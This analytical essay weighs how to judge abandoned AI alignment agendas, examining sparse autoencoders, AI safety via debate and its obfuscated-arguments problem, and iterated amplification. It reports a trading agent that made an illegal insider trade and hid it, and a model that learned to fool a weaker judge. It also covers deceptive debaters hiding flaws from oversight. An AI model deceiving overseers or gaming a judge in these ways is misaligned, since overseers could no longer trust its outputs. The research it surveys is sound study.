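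Alignment researchers have strong reasons to be polite about an agenda they leave. The field is small, and a former colleague may review the champion's next grant application. Saying in public that an agenda has failed can also hurt the people still working on it, some of whom the champion probably recruited. So departing champions are likely to stress a new opportunity or a family move and leave out their doubts. But some have an incentive to exaggerate how hopeless the agenda was, because that would justify abandoning years of work.

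A friendly exit can also keep people quiet afterwards. König and colleagues surveyed 164 Germans who had resigned from a job. The 67 who had been given an exit interview reported less willingness to complain about their former employer than the rest. The interview may not have been the cause, because how people resigned affected their chances of getting one. Either way, a champion who leaves on good terms may be especially unlikely to criticise the agenda in public.

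Silence is therefore weak evidence that a champion still believed in the agenda. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of champions who lose faith say so publicly, and that 2% of those who leave for other reasons say the same, perhaps to justify the move. A public statement of lost faith then has a likelihood ratio of 30/2, or 15, for loss of faith over other reasons, while silence has a ratio of 70/98, or about 0.7. If both explanations start out equally likely, a statement raises the probability that the champion had lost faith to 94%, but silence lowers it only to 42%.

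### Honest mistakes about one's own motives

A champion may also be sincere but wrong about why they left. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

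Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by looking for a plausible cause, because they can't observe the process that produced the choice. In one of their experiments, students read an extract from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage had no detectable effect on how moving students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it made the extract more moving. Students who had not read the passage predicted much the same effect when the researchers showed it to them. This suggests that if any outsider could have guessed the reason a champion gives for leaving, the champion may have been guessing too.

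Other psychologists disputed these conclusions. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and incomplete, and *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts them with Ericsson and Simon, who defended verbal reports in 1984. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. A champion may also think about leaving for months, much longer than the few seconds it takes to choose stockings.

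Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people report accurately when the real influence is noticeable and plausible. A failed experiment is usually both. A gradual loss of enthusiasm after a favourite collaborator moves away is much easier to miss, or to mistake for a judgement about the research. So champions are probably more reliable about which results disappointed them than about how much those results contributed to their decision to leave.

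### A procedure for weighing a statement

These findings suggest five questions to ask about any stated reason:

1. When did the champion give it? A memo or grant report from before the decision is best, because the champion had no exit to justify yet. Later accounts may be more candid but rely on memory, so it helps to have both and compare them.
2. Who was the audience? An employer, a funder and a close friend may each hear a different reason. A doubt that appears in all three versions deserves more weight.
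3. What did it cost the speaker? Admitting that one's own method failed can damage a reputation, so few people will say it without believing it. Announcing an exciting new job costs nothing.
4. How specific is it? "I wanted a change" is compatible with every explanation in the table. It is much more useful to know which problem resisted which attempts, and what would have changed the champion's mind.
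5. Can anyone check it? Data, code and dated documents allow other people to test the claim without trusting the person who made it.

A reason that hurts the person who gives it is less likely to be dishonest, but it may still be self-deception, since people can sacrifice a lot for a mistaken belief. Checking protects against both, so it should count for most when the answers conflict. But the check has to show that the reason explains the departure. A hospital letter could confirm that a champion was ill without showing that they would otherwise have stayed.

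### Sparse autoencoders: a team that stayed

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, published negative results about one of its main methods and gave research on it lower priority. The researchers partly left that agenda but stayed at the company.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rebuilds those activations from a few items in a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each item, or latent, will match a concept people can understand. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with the dictionary, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a practical task where SAEs should help. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

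The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the activations. The team trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including some with unfamiliar "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The researchers expected classifiers that used only a few latents to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because they would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

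Instead, the linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A classifier with a single latent couldn't fit the training data. One with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes on the SAEs' rebuilt activations lost less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but 0.039 to 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the SAEs were discarding relevant information.

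This stated reason does well on most of the five questions. The team had put a lot of work into SAEs and had released a set of its own, so the admission went against its own interests. The reason was also specific, and other groups could run similar tests. The researchers weren't leaving, so they didn't need to be polite about a departure, although they still had to justify their next projects.

Smith and colleagues said their own result would not have been enough to make them change direction. They also relied on negative findings from parallel projects. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match the apparent successes of SAEs. This wasn't fully independent confirmation, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects. But bias towards a negative result seems unlikely. *Takeaways from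 our recent work on SAE probing* says the researchers on the parallel project "really wanted SAEs to win", but promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough rival method.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fault in SAEs was fundamental, so it was unclear how much promise SAEs had lost. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might do badly. Or these SAEs may have learned the right concepts poorly, which better training could fix. The team had even become unsure whether an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

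The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because they had helped the team notice that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and correcting such flaws benefited the linear probes too. The researchers argued that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and that it had probably invested too much in them, but they still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling model behaviour. They said they might return to the research if its main problems became more tractable.

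Research on SAEs continued into 2026, and the results were still discouraging. Because the true concepts in real language models are unknown, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used artificial data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Smith and colleagues had already advised researchers to spend much less effort on improving that kind of reconstruction score. Artificial data may be a poor guide to real language models, but the result supports the team's judgement, which scrutiny of its motives could not do.

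### Garriga-Alonso: a researcher who left

Garriga-Alonso, by contrast, left in December 2025 because he expected existing methods to be enough. He had argued this in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, an essay online by 27 November. It discussed an experiment in which a ChatGPT-based trading agent made an illegal insider trade and hid it. Garriga-Alonso thought the model had inferred that its managers wanted this. He pointed out that clear instructions for or against this moved the rate of misbehaviour to nearly 100% or nearly 0%. He also cited work by Cundy and Gleave, who cut a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5% by using a lie detector in training. He expected developers to be able to use each aligned model to help supervise and align the next.

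The essay appeared before he left, though he may already have decided to go. It made specific arguments against the importance of his own field. He also invited other researchers to attack it and admitted that he was not fully convinced. For these reasons, he probably meant what he said. But the essay also listed causes he thought deserved more attention, including factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, so he may have left partly because other work appealed to him.

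He was not the only one to become more optimistic. In January 2026, as Transformer reported, Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. But three prominent researchers told Transformer that the hardest part of the problem was still ahead. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger said that the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected many methods to start failing once models far exceeded human ability.

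Garriga-Alonso had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that current models may be too weak to take over, but they are also too weak to hide a plot in their written reasoning, and nobody had seen them plotting to take over the world. He saw no reason why they should suddenly start. The lack of visible plotting is some evidence about the models he was discussing, but much weaker evidence about the models that worry his critics, which are later ones that can hide their reasoning.

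Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt have careers invested in alignment, and Garriga-Alonso had warned that people have an incentive to exaggerate the problem they work on. But they did not deny the progress. Leike agreed that developers can improve safeguards step by step as models improve, and Greenblatt said that basic methods for overseeing stronger models had worked better than he expected. They had seen much of the same progress and stayed. The disagreement is mostly about whether that progress will carry over to superhuman systems, and we can't settle that by studying more closely why one researcher left.

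## Judging the open problems left behind

An agenda that fades leaves unsolved problems, whether it was hopeless or lost its only researcher a month before a breakthrough. If nearly every abandoned agenda leaves some, their existence has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and doesn't help us judge the agenda's promise. Sceptics nonetheless treat these problems as proof that the agenda failed, and supporters treat them as work waiting for someone to do it. A list such as the eight problems in MIRI's machine learning agenda shows what MIRI hoped to solve, but not how close it came to solving them.

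It is more useful to ask what state the problems were in when work stopped:

- Did anyone know what to try next? An untested idea gives a successor somewhere to start. If the last researchers had run out of ideas, a successor needs a new insight as well as a salary.
- Had recent attempts made progress? Steady partial results just before a departure suggest that the departure interrupted something. Several years of failed attempts by capable people suggest the opposite.
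- Was there an agreed test for a solution? Without one, people can disagree indefinitely about whether the work is getting anywhere, and a successor may solve a different problem from the one that mattered.
- Did anyone later solve the problem, using means available when work stopped? If so, the problem was probably tractable all along. A solution that needed later mathematics, bigger models or help from AI suggests that the champion was right to leave it alone for a while. A problem that nobody has tried since tells us very little.

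### Lakatos and Laudan on promise

In work published around 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge a whole research programme. He argued that scientists protect a core of assumptions by adjusting the ideas around it when something goes wrong. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be right, and degenerating if they only explain away the latest failure. Alignment agendas tend to produce methods and theorems instead of predictions, so the nearest equivalent is to ask whether an adjustment achieved anything beyond fixing the fault that prompted it.

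Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no time limit. A programme can degenerate for decades and then recover, so no one can use the label "degenerating" to decide when to quit. Lakatos accepted that someone could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, provided they admitted its poor record.

In his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*, Larry Laudan separated reasons to accept a theory from reasons to pursue it. Scientists can reasonably work on an idea they don't yet believe if it has been solving problems faster than its rivals. Reasons to pursue an agenda are closer to what a funder needs to know, since an agenda can deserve another two years of work long before anyone should rely on its methods.

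Laudan's measure, the rate of progress, depends on how many people are working. If three researchers solve three problems a year and two of them leave, the rate will probably drop to one, even though the remaining problems are no harder. The agenda would then look less worth pursuing simply because two researchers left. Progress per researcher is a fairer measure, but it still undervalues an agenda that has lost its best researcher.

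### What debate was supposed to do

AI safety via debate is a good agenda to try these tests on, because researchers have stated its central problem precisely enough to prove things about it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in front of a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The judge may know far less than the debaters. In a small experiment, agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

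The proposal also had a theoretical argument. A judge working alone can check answers to problems in NP, which are problems whose answers come with a short proof. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

The judge can evaluate a long argument by checking a single step, because an honest debater can narrow down where a mistake is. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. The honest debater says which half contains the error, then which quarter, and after ten such choices the judge has only one step to check. But the honest debater has to know where the error is. Irving and colleagues guaranteed this in their theory by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power, which real AI systems don't have.

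### A flaw that neither side can find

Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that at first the researchers could repair each fault they found. They introduced a fixed format when dishonest debaters dodged questions, and added cross-examination when debaters exploited ambiguous wording. Then they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They had no repair for these "obfuscated arguments".

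In the 1,024-step example, an honest debater who can't tell which half is wrong has to guess ten times, and will reach the error in only one debate out of 1,024. If the judge checks ten steps at random instead, the chance of finding the error is about 1%. The judge would see ten correct steps 99% of the time if the argument has one error and 100% of the time if it has none. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.01, so the judge learns almost nothing from seeing them. The honest debater can insist that the argument contains a mistake, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

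Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody has factored. A quick test proves that it has prime factors, but a dishonest debater can claim that it has none below some value X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge in practice, because the two sides' arguments look so different. But as far as they could tell, they could build less obvious versions for every physics question they were studying.

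Debate research was stuck in 2020, but its researchers still had ideas. Barnes and Christiano suggested looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or for ways to trust what a model has learned without checking it through debate. They also thought theory or machine learning experiments would help more than further debates between people. A successor would have had a direction to work in, but no specific method to try.

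### How prover-estimator debate responds

Three years later, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced a new protocol in which an honest debater with realistic computing power could beat a dishonest one with far more. But the debaters must write out the entire argument in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 forum post, explains that the written argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own route to the answer is short.

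Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to zooming in, but no longer required the opponent to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, and the estimator, Bob, proceed as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward to the extent that his estimate agrees with her.
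2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice gains if these probabilities conflict with Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if they conflict in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two of them repeat the process on it for higher stakes.
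6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far out Bob's estimate was, and whether she predicted the direction.

Suppose Alice splits the flawed 1,024-step argument in half ten times. Bob doesn't know where the error is, but he can still hold that the conclusion is certainly false by saying, at each split, that exactly one half contains the error and that each half is equally likely to. By the last round, he gives the remaining step a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being correct. If Alice bets that this is too low, she usually wins, but only 1/1,024 of the stake. In one debate out of 1,024 she has picked the false step and loses almost the whole stake, so on average she gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

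Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do something similar against any dishonest strategy. If each claim splits into only a few subclaims, he can make estimates whose errors Alice can't predict, without much more computing power than she has.

If an honest Alice's argument fails whenever a single step fails, Bob can falsely claim that one of the 1,024 steps is wrong, and each of his estimates will still be nearly right. She would gain only a thousandth of the stake by exposing him. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is *ρ*-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most *ε* changes the probability of the conclusion by at most *ρε*.

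For example, suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. About a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so *ρ* is about 4, however many studies there are. If a conclusion needs all its subclaims to be true, *ρ* equals the number of subclaims. The protocol rejects fragile arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but doesn't help liars.

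### What it leaves unsolved

Besides stability, the proof assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim herself, that Bob has access to whatever Alice knows, and that the human judges the last claim correctly. The guarantee holds only on average across questions. The proof's limit on Bob's computing power includes a factor of 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

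Even a perfect debate protocol would not be enough to show that an AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists four claims that a safety case would need: that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest once in use, and that the setting it is used in can tolerate some errors. Prover-estimator debate mainly supports the second claim.

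Barnes commented on the forum announcement of the new protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). She praised the mathematics but said the protocol did not solve the examples in her original report. A judge could always guard against liars by rejecting every suspicious argument, but she had wanted a way to recognise the honest arguments among them. Another commenter, Jacob Pfau, thought most people who knew about the problem should see the result as significant progress. Irving said he agreed with Barnes. The field had no agreed test for a solution, and people who had thought about the problem for years could interpret the same theorem differently.

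The main theorem in the first version was also wrong, because it defined stability incorrectly. Three other theorists, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error and became co-authors on the corrected version of July 2026.

### New theory and experiments in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice says which of her subclaims are true. Bob wins immediately if he can show that her argument is too fragile. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim. He never needs to know which subclaim is false. If Alice is lying, each round has at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of landing on another lie, so a debate of *d* rounds catches her with probability at least 1/*ρᵈ*.

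If each claim rests on 99 papers, *ρ* is 4 and the debate has three rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate. Running about 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching it, whereas checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. The guarantee holds for every question, not only on average.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can ask people questions but can't use knowledge of how they reach their answers. For a 1,024-step argument in which every step must be right, any checker that is correct 95% of the time needs at least 922 human judgements. So part of the problem that stopped work in 2020 was impossible to solve in that form, whether or not its champions stayed. A future protocol might avoid the limit by relaxing the black-box assumption, but Li and colleagues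 leave open how to do that.

This is the best evidence that debate is progressive in Lakatos's sense. The stability condition began as a way to make one protocol work, and it led to a limit on a whole class of protocols. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) proved that a judge needs to read at most 23 bits of a debate about a calculation with a million elementary operations. This theoretical result is less relevant here because it assumes all-powerful debaters, who would never fail to find a flaw.

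The year's experiments were more encouraging about debate in general than about obfuscated arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up much better. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. But the team had to limit critiques to 150 words, because critics otherwise beat the judge by writing at length.

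People also seem to benefit from watching debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debates between AI systems raised people's accuracy on unfamiliar technical topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer didn't help. Weaker AI judges gained little in most settings, and some got worse. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so there was little opportunity to hide a flaw in a long argument.

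In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models on prover-estimator debate, but the models failed to learn it. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60% and the prover hardly changed. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. I think small models, noisy judging and incoherent subclaims could explain the failure just as well. They did not test obfuscation, and they say their results don't refute the theory.

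Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the original report were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. In 2026 he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that current models' adversarial reasoning breaks down after a couple of turns, and that the obfuscated arguments problem still had no good solution. Nobody yet knows how often capable AI debaters would encounter it.

### Did Irving's exit cause the slow years?

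The theory of debate made little visible progress between the 2020 report and the 2023 protocol. Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind around the start of this period, so his departure is an obvious possible explanation.

| Date | Irving | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | At OpenAI | Original proposal |
| 2020 | Gives feedback on the report | Report on obfuscated arguments |
| By May 2022 | At DeepMind | |
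| November 2023 | At Google DeepMind | Doubly-efficient debate |
| April 2024 | Joins the UK AI Safety Institute, later the AI Security Institute (AISI) | |
| June 2025 | At AISI | Prover-estimator debate |

The date of Irving's move to DeepMind is the least certain. He remembers discussions at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, and his list of forum posts includes a DeepMind recruitment notice from May 2022. Barnes and Christiano thanked him for feedback in 2020 but did not list him among the project's researchers, which suggests that he had already left OpenAI.

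He kept working on debate after changing employers, so he did not leave the agenda. He may have paused, because none of his forum post titles mention debate before June 2024, and then four do within about a year. But the list of posts omits the 2023 paper, so it is a poor guide to when he resumed.

The technical obstacle explains the end of the OpenAI experiments better than his exit does. Barnes and Christiano kept finding and repairing faults until they met one they couldn't repair. Both could lead the work, and Christiano had co-written the original proposal. Barnes was still at OpenAI in April 2021, when she discussed debate on the alignment podcast AXRP. Researchers outside OpenAI had also taken an interest in debate before the report, publishing theoretical papers such as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019).

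The obstacle could also have been one reason Irving left OpenAI. Barnes and Christiano credited him and others with raising the general problem several years before their report, so he probably knew about it while he was there. But he published new debate protocols at each of his next two employers, which he would have been unlikely to do if he had given up on debate. In *Why I joined AISI*, he complained that progress on known safety problems had been slow, but said he was still hopeful about many approaches if researchers had enough time. He then worked a good deal on debate at AISI before leaving in 2026 for family reasons.

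A shortage of theorists probably made the stall longer. Much of the later theory could have been developed in 2020, because the optimisation method behind Bob's estimates dates from 2003 and the measure of fragility in Li and colleagues' protocol had been published by 2016. But one closely related idea, about predictions that nobody can distinguish from the truth, appeared only in 2021, and recognising which old tools to use may have been the hard part. If Irving did pause, his absence added to the shortage. But we have no good reason to think he would have found the later protocols sooner by staying at OpenAI, where the work had been mostly experimental.

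A partial solution co-written by the original champion is strong evidence that he still believed in the agenda, and good evidence that some of the problem was tractable. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agenda needed him. He may have been one of the few people willing to try, or his team may have got there first. Champions also have an incentive to oversell such results, and Barnes thought the title "Avoiding Obfuscation" was a bit misleading. But other people can check a proof, whoever wrote it. Chen, Li and Xun did so, found the mistake, and later wrote the October 2026 paper with Brown-Cohen but without Irving.

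## Checking whether others took up the work

Outside uptake is work on an agenda by people who were not the champion's colleagues, students or co-authors. Newcomers such as Chen, Li and Xun, who corrected the debate proof, are useful evidence of an agenda's promise because they can work on whatever they like. Champions, and students whose theses depend on the agenda, have reasons to defend it after it stops looking promising. If an agenda still had promise when its champion left, some outsiders should have had reason to work on it.

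### How to count outsiders

As when measuring decline, an investigator should search for work on the agenda's problems, not just for its name, because outsiders are the least likely to know the name. For example, a search for ways to limit how strongly an AI optimizes an unreliable score could find work by a statistician who had never heard of quantilization.

The next step is to list the champion's circle as it stood on the day of the departure, without adding anyone who joined later. Otherwise, every outsider who later writes a paper with an insider is reclassified as an insider, and the count misses the most successful uptake. Chen, Li and Xun, for example, are now Irving's co-authors, but they weren't when they found the error. People whose work the champion paid for are harder to classify. They may never have worked in the same office as the champion or written a paper with them, but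 they aren't independent judges of the agenda, so it is safer to include them in the circle.

The investigator can then count each group's work over equal periods before and after the departure, leaving a gap of a year or so for papers that were already under way. The same counts for similar agendas whose champions stayed show how much of any change comes from growth in the field. Here is an invented example, with papers counted over three years on each side of the departure:

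| | Insiders, before | Insiders, after | Outsiders, before | Outsiders, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda A | 12 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Agenda B | 12 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Similar agendas whose champions stayed (average) | 12 | 14 | 4 | 6 |

Both agendas lost nine insider papers, so someone who followed only the champion's old group would think they had suffered the same fate. To find the change in outside work that the field's growth doesn't explain, subtract the change among the similar agendas:

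Agenda A: (12 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 6

Agenda B: (3 − 4) − (6 − 4) = −3

Agenda A gained six more outside papers than expected. Researchers with no ties to the champion still thought its problems were worth working on, so loss of promise poorly explains why the insiders stopped publishing. The departure probably broke up the group, but the agenda itself hardly declined, since the total fell only from 16 papers to 15. Some of the newcomers may have come because the champion had left, as outsiders seem to do when a field's leading scientist dies, but they were unlikely to take up a problem they thought was hopeless.

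Agenda B is harder to interpret. Its total fell from 16 papers to 6, and outsiders wrote three fewer than expected. Either a loss of promise or a departure that discouraged outsiders would explain this.

### When nobody comes

Outsiders may stay away from an agenda because its ideas are poor, but also because the papers are hard to follow, no funder will pay a newcomer to work on it, or progress depends on intuitions that only the champion had. A new paradigm may also have drawn everyone's attention elsewhere. If the champion's employer kept the results private, outsiders could not have built on them.

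A promising agenda has to get past all of these obstacles to gain outsiders. If there are four, and it has an independent 70% chance of getting past each, it gains outsiders only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the time. If an unpromising agenda gains them 6% of the time, the likelihood ratio for promise is 24/6, or 4, when there is uptake and 76/94, or about 0.8, when there is none. Starting from even odds, uptake raises the probability that the agenda was promising to 80%, while its absence lowers it only to 45%.

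An investigator can learn more by finding out where potential successors stopped. Rejected grant applications suggest that they lacked money, and an inability to extend papers they admired suggests that they lacked knowledge. A capable outsider who spent six months on the problem and can explain why they failed is a much better source than any number of people who never looked at it.

Uptake can mislead too, because researchers follow fashion. If the DeepMind team was right that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders, a count of outside papers at the height of the enthusiasm would have overstated the method's promise. Similarly, if ten groups start work after one foundation offers grants, their uptake shows only that the foundation judged the agenda promising and that the groups were willing to take the money. It helps to check whether outsiders solved any of the problems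 on the original list, and whether they carried on once the money or excitement ran out.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano's proposal for iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), aims to build a strong overseer from many calls to a weaker one that people already trust. In one version, the process starts with an AI assistant that imitates a person. Each round then has three steps:

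1. A person takes a hard question, splits it into parts and gives each part to a copy of the assistant.
2. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the whole question.
3. Developers train a new assistant to produce that answer directly, and it replaces the old one in the next round.

If the person consults ten copies each time, the first new assistant imitates the work of 11 people, the second 111 and the third 1,111. The hope is that the assistants become much more capable than any person while keeping the intentions of the people they imitate.

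The agenda requires that hard questions can be split into parts that people can answer separately, without seeing the whole. Ought, a non-profit research lab, set out to test this idea, which it called factored cognition. By late 2019 Christiano had donated to Ought, called it one of the most promising projects in alignment and helped to devise one of the strategies it was considering. Barnes gave regular feedback on its experiments. An investigator should therefore count Ought as part of Christiano's circle rather than as an outsider, and treat its work as a test of the agenda by people who wanted the agenda to succeed.

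### What Ought tested

Ought (2018) reported in its July update that it had built two software prototypes but had not yet seriously tested factored cognition. That autumn Ben Goldhaber, with input from Ought's team, ran a relay in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on 40 mathematical problems. Each player spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed their notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. They solved four problems in 48 hours of total working time. A chain of 41 players failed to solve one problem, probably in part because nobody noticed that one line of code was wrong. But the players had little practice, and 15 of the 40 problems had five players or fewer, so the relay is weak evidence of what a trained team could do.

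In its early experiments, Ought asked people to produce answers in pieces. In March 2019 it switched to asking them to check answers in pieces, partly because any interesting task needed an enormous tree of sub-questions. In the new version, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters of the review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was honest while the other was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one a fresh judge used the same process to decide which expert's reply to believe.

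These trees also grew too large. One ran for more than two months, through 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments, without producing an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) acknowledges that the lab had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought simplified the task for its last published experiment of this kind. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each participant rated a single step without seeing the others, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought (2020) reported these results:

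| What participants judged | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim with sub-claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The method caught nearly all the false claims, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rules for combining people's ratings after seeing the data, separately for each row. Two other rules it tried on the full arguments gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. Amplification depends on larger trees doing better than small ones, and the results can't show whether they do, because with about 50 arguments, chance alone typically shifts the accuracy by about seven percentage points, more than the gap between the last two rows.

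Some of the mistakes came from the rules of the experiment. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review showed that they were older, and one was a college graduate, but the second expert could reply only with short quotations and couldn't find one that settled it. Ought planned to allow explanations as well as quotations, and to try deeper trees.

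Ought seems never to have published those follow-ups. A LessWrong reader of *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* asked what had happened to them and what the inconclusive results implied for this kind of alignment work. According to its *Updates* page, Ought moved on to forecasting and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant.

Ought's staff explained the change in a question-and-answer session in August 2022. When an experiment failed, they found it hard to tell whether they had chosen the wrong task or the method itself didn't work. A product gave them real tasks and faster feedback. They had stopped their experiments on people but kept the principle behind them, factored cognition, and regarded Elicit as an implementation of it. For example, to find out whether a study was double-blind, Elicit could check whether there was a placebo, which paragraphs mentioned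 placebos, and what each of those paragraphs said.

Elicit later became an independent company and raised $9 million in venture funding. That was outside support for a research tool, not for the alignment agenda. Customers want Elicit to find and summarise research, and it can do that well whether or not factored cognition would produce a trustworthy overseer for superhuman AI.

### Who else was interested?

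During the same session, someone asked whether anyone outside Elicit was still researching factored cognition. In a forum post collected in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, Ought's co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller named Sam Bowman at New York University, Alex Gray at OpenAI and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind as people interested in working on it. He also mentioned language model research that broke reasoning into separate steps but didn't use the term "factored cognition".

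Three interested people are weak evidence of uptake, because being interested takes much less effort than a year's work. Christiano had also worked for Gray's employer, so Gray may not count as an outsider. The research under other names is more encouraging, although the researchers may have wanted only better answers, without thinking about how to oversee a more capable system. Stuhlmüller wrote his list to answer a question in a forum thread, so it can't replace a proper count.

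Christiano had started to doubt the original form of iterated amplification before Ought ran most of its experiments. He later recalled thinking until mid-2017 that something like it might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he had decided that it needed more fundamental additions. One problem was learning from large amounts of data. An answer may depend on intermediate results, such as statistics summarising half of a dataset, that are too large for the model to memorise and take too much work to recompute each time. He also came to think that amplification and debate probably wouldn't work with very large trees, for the kinds of reasons given in Barnes's report on obfuscated arguments.

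He partly attributed his earlier optimism to not having worked through enough examples. He moved to more applied research in 2016, and his views on the theory changed more slowly after that. He denied that doubts about the algorithms eventually took him back to theory, but he did start developing a different algorithm to deal with the problems he had found.

This order of events suggests that the original version lost promise while its champion was still involved. It doesn't show that the broader idea was hopeless, and Christiano still supported Ought after forming these doubts. If large trees were much of the problem, the recent progress on debate may have made amplification more promising too, though someone would have to work out the connection.

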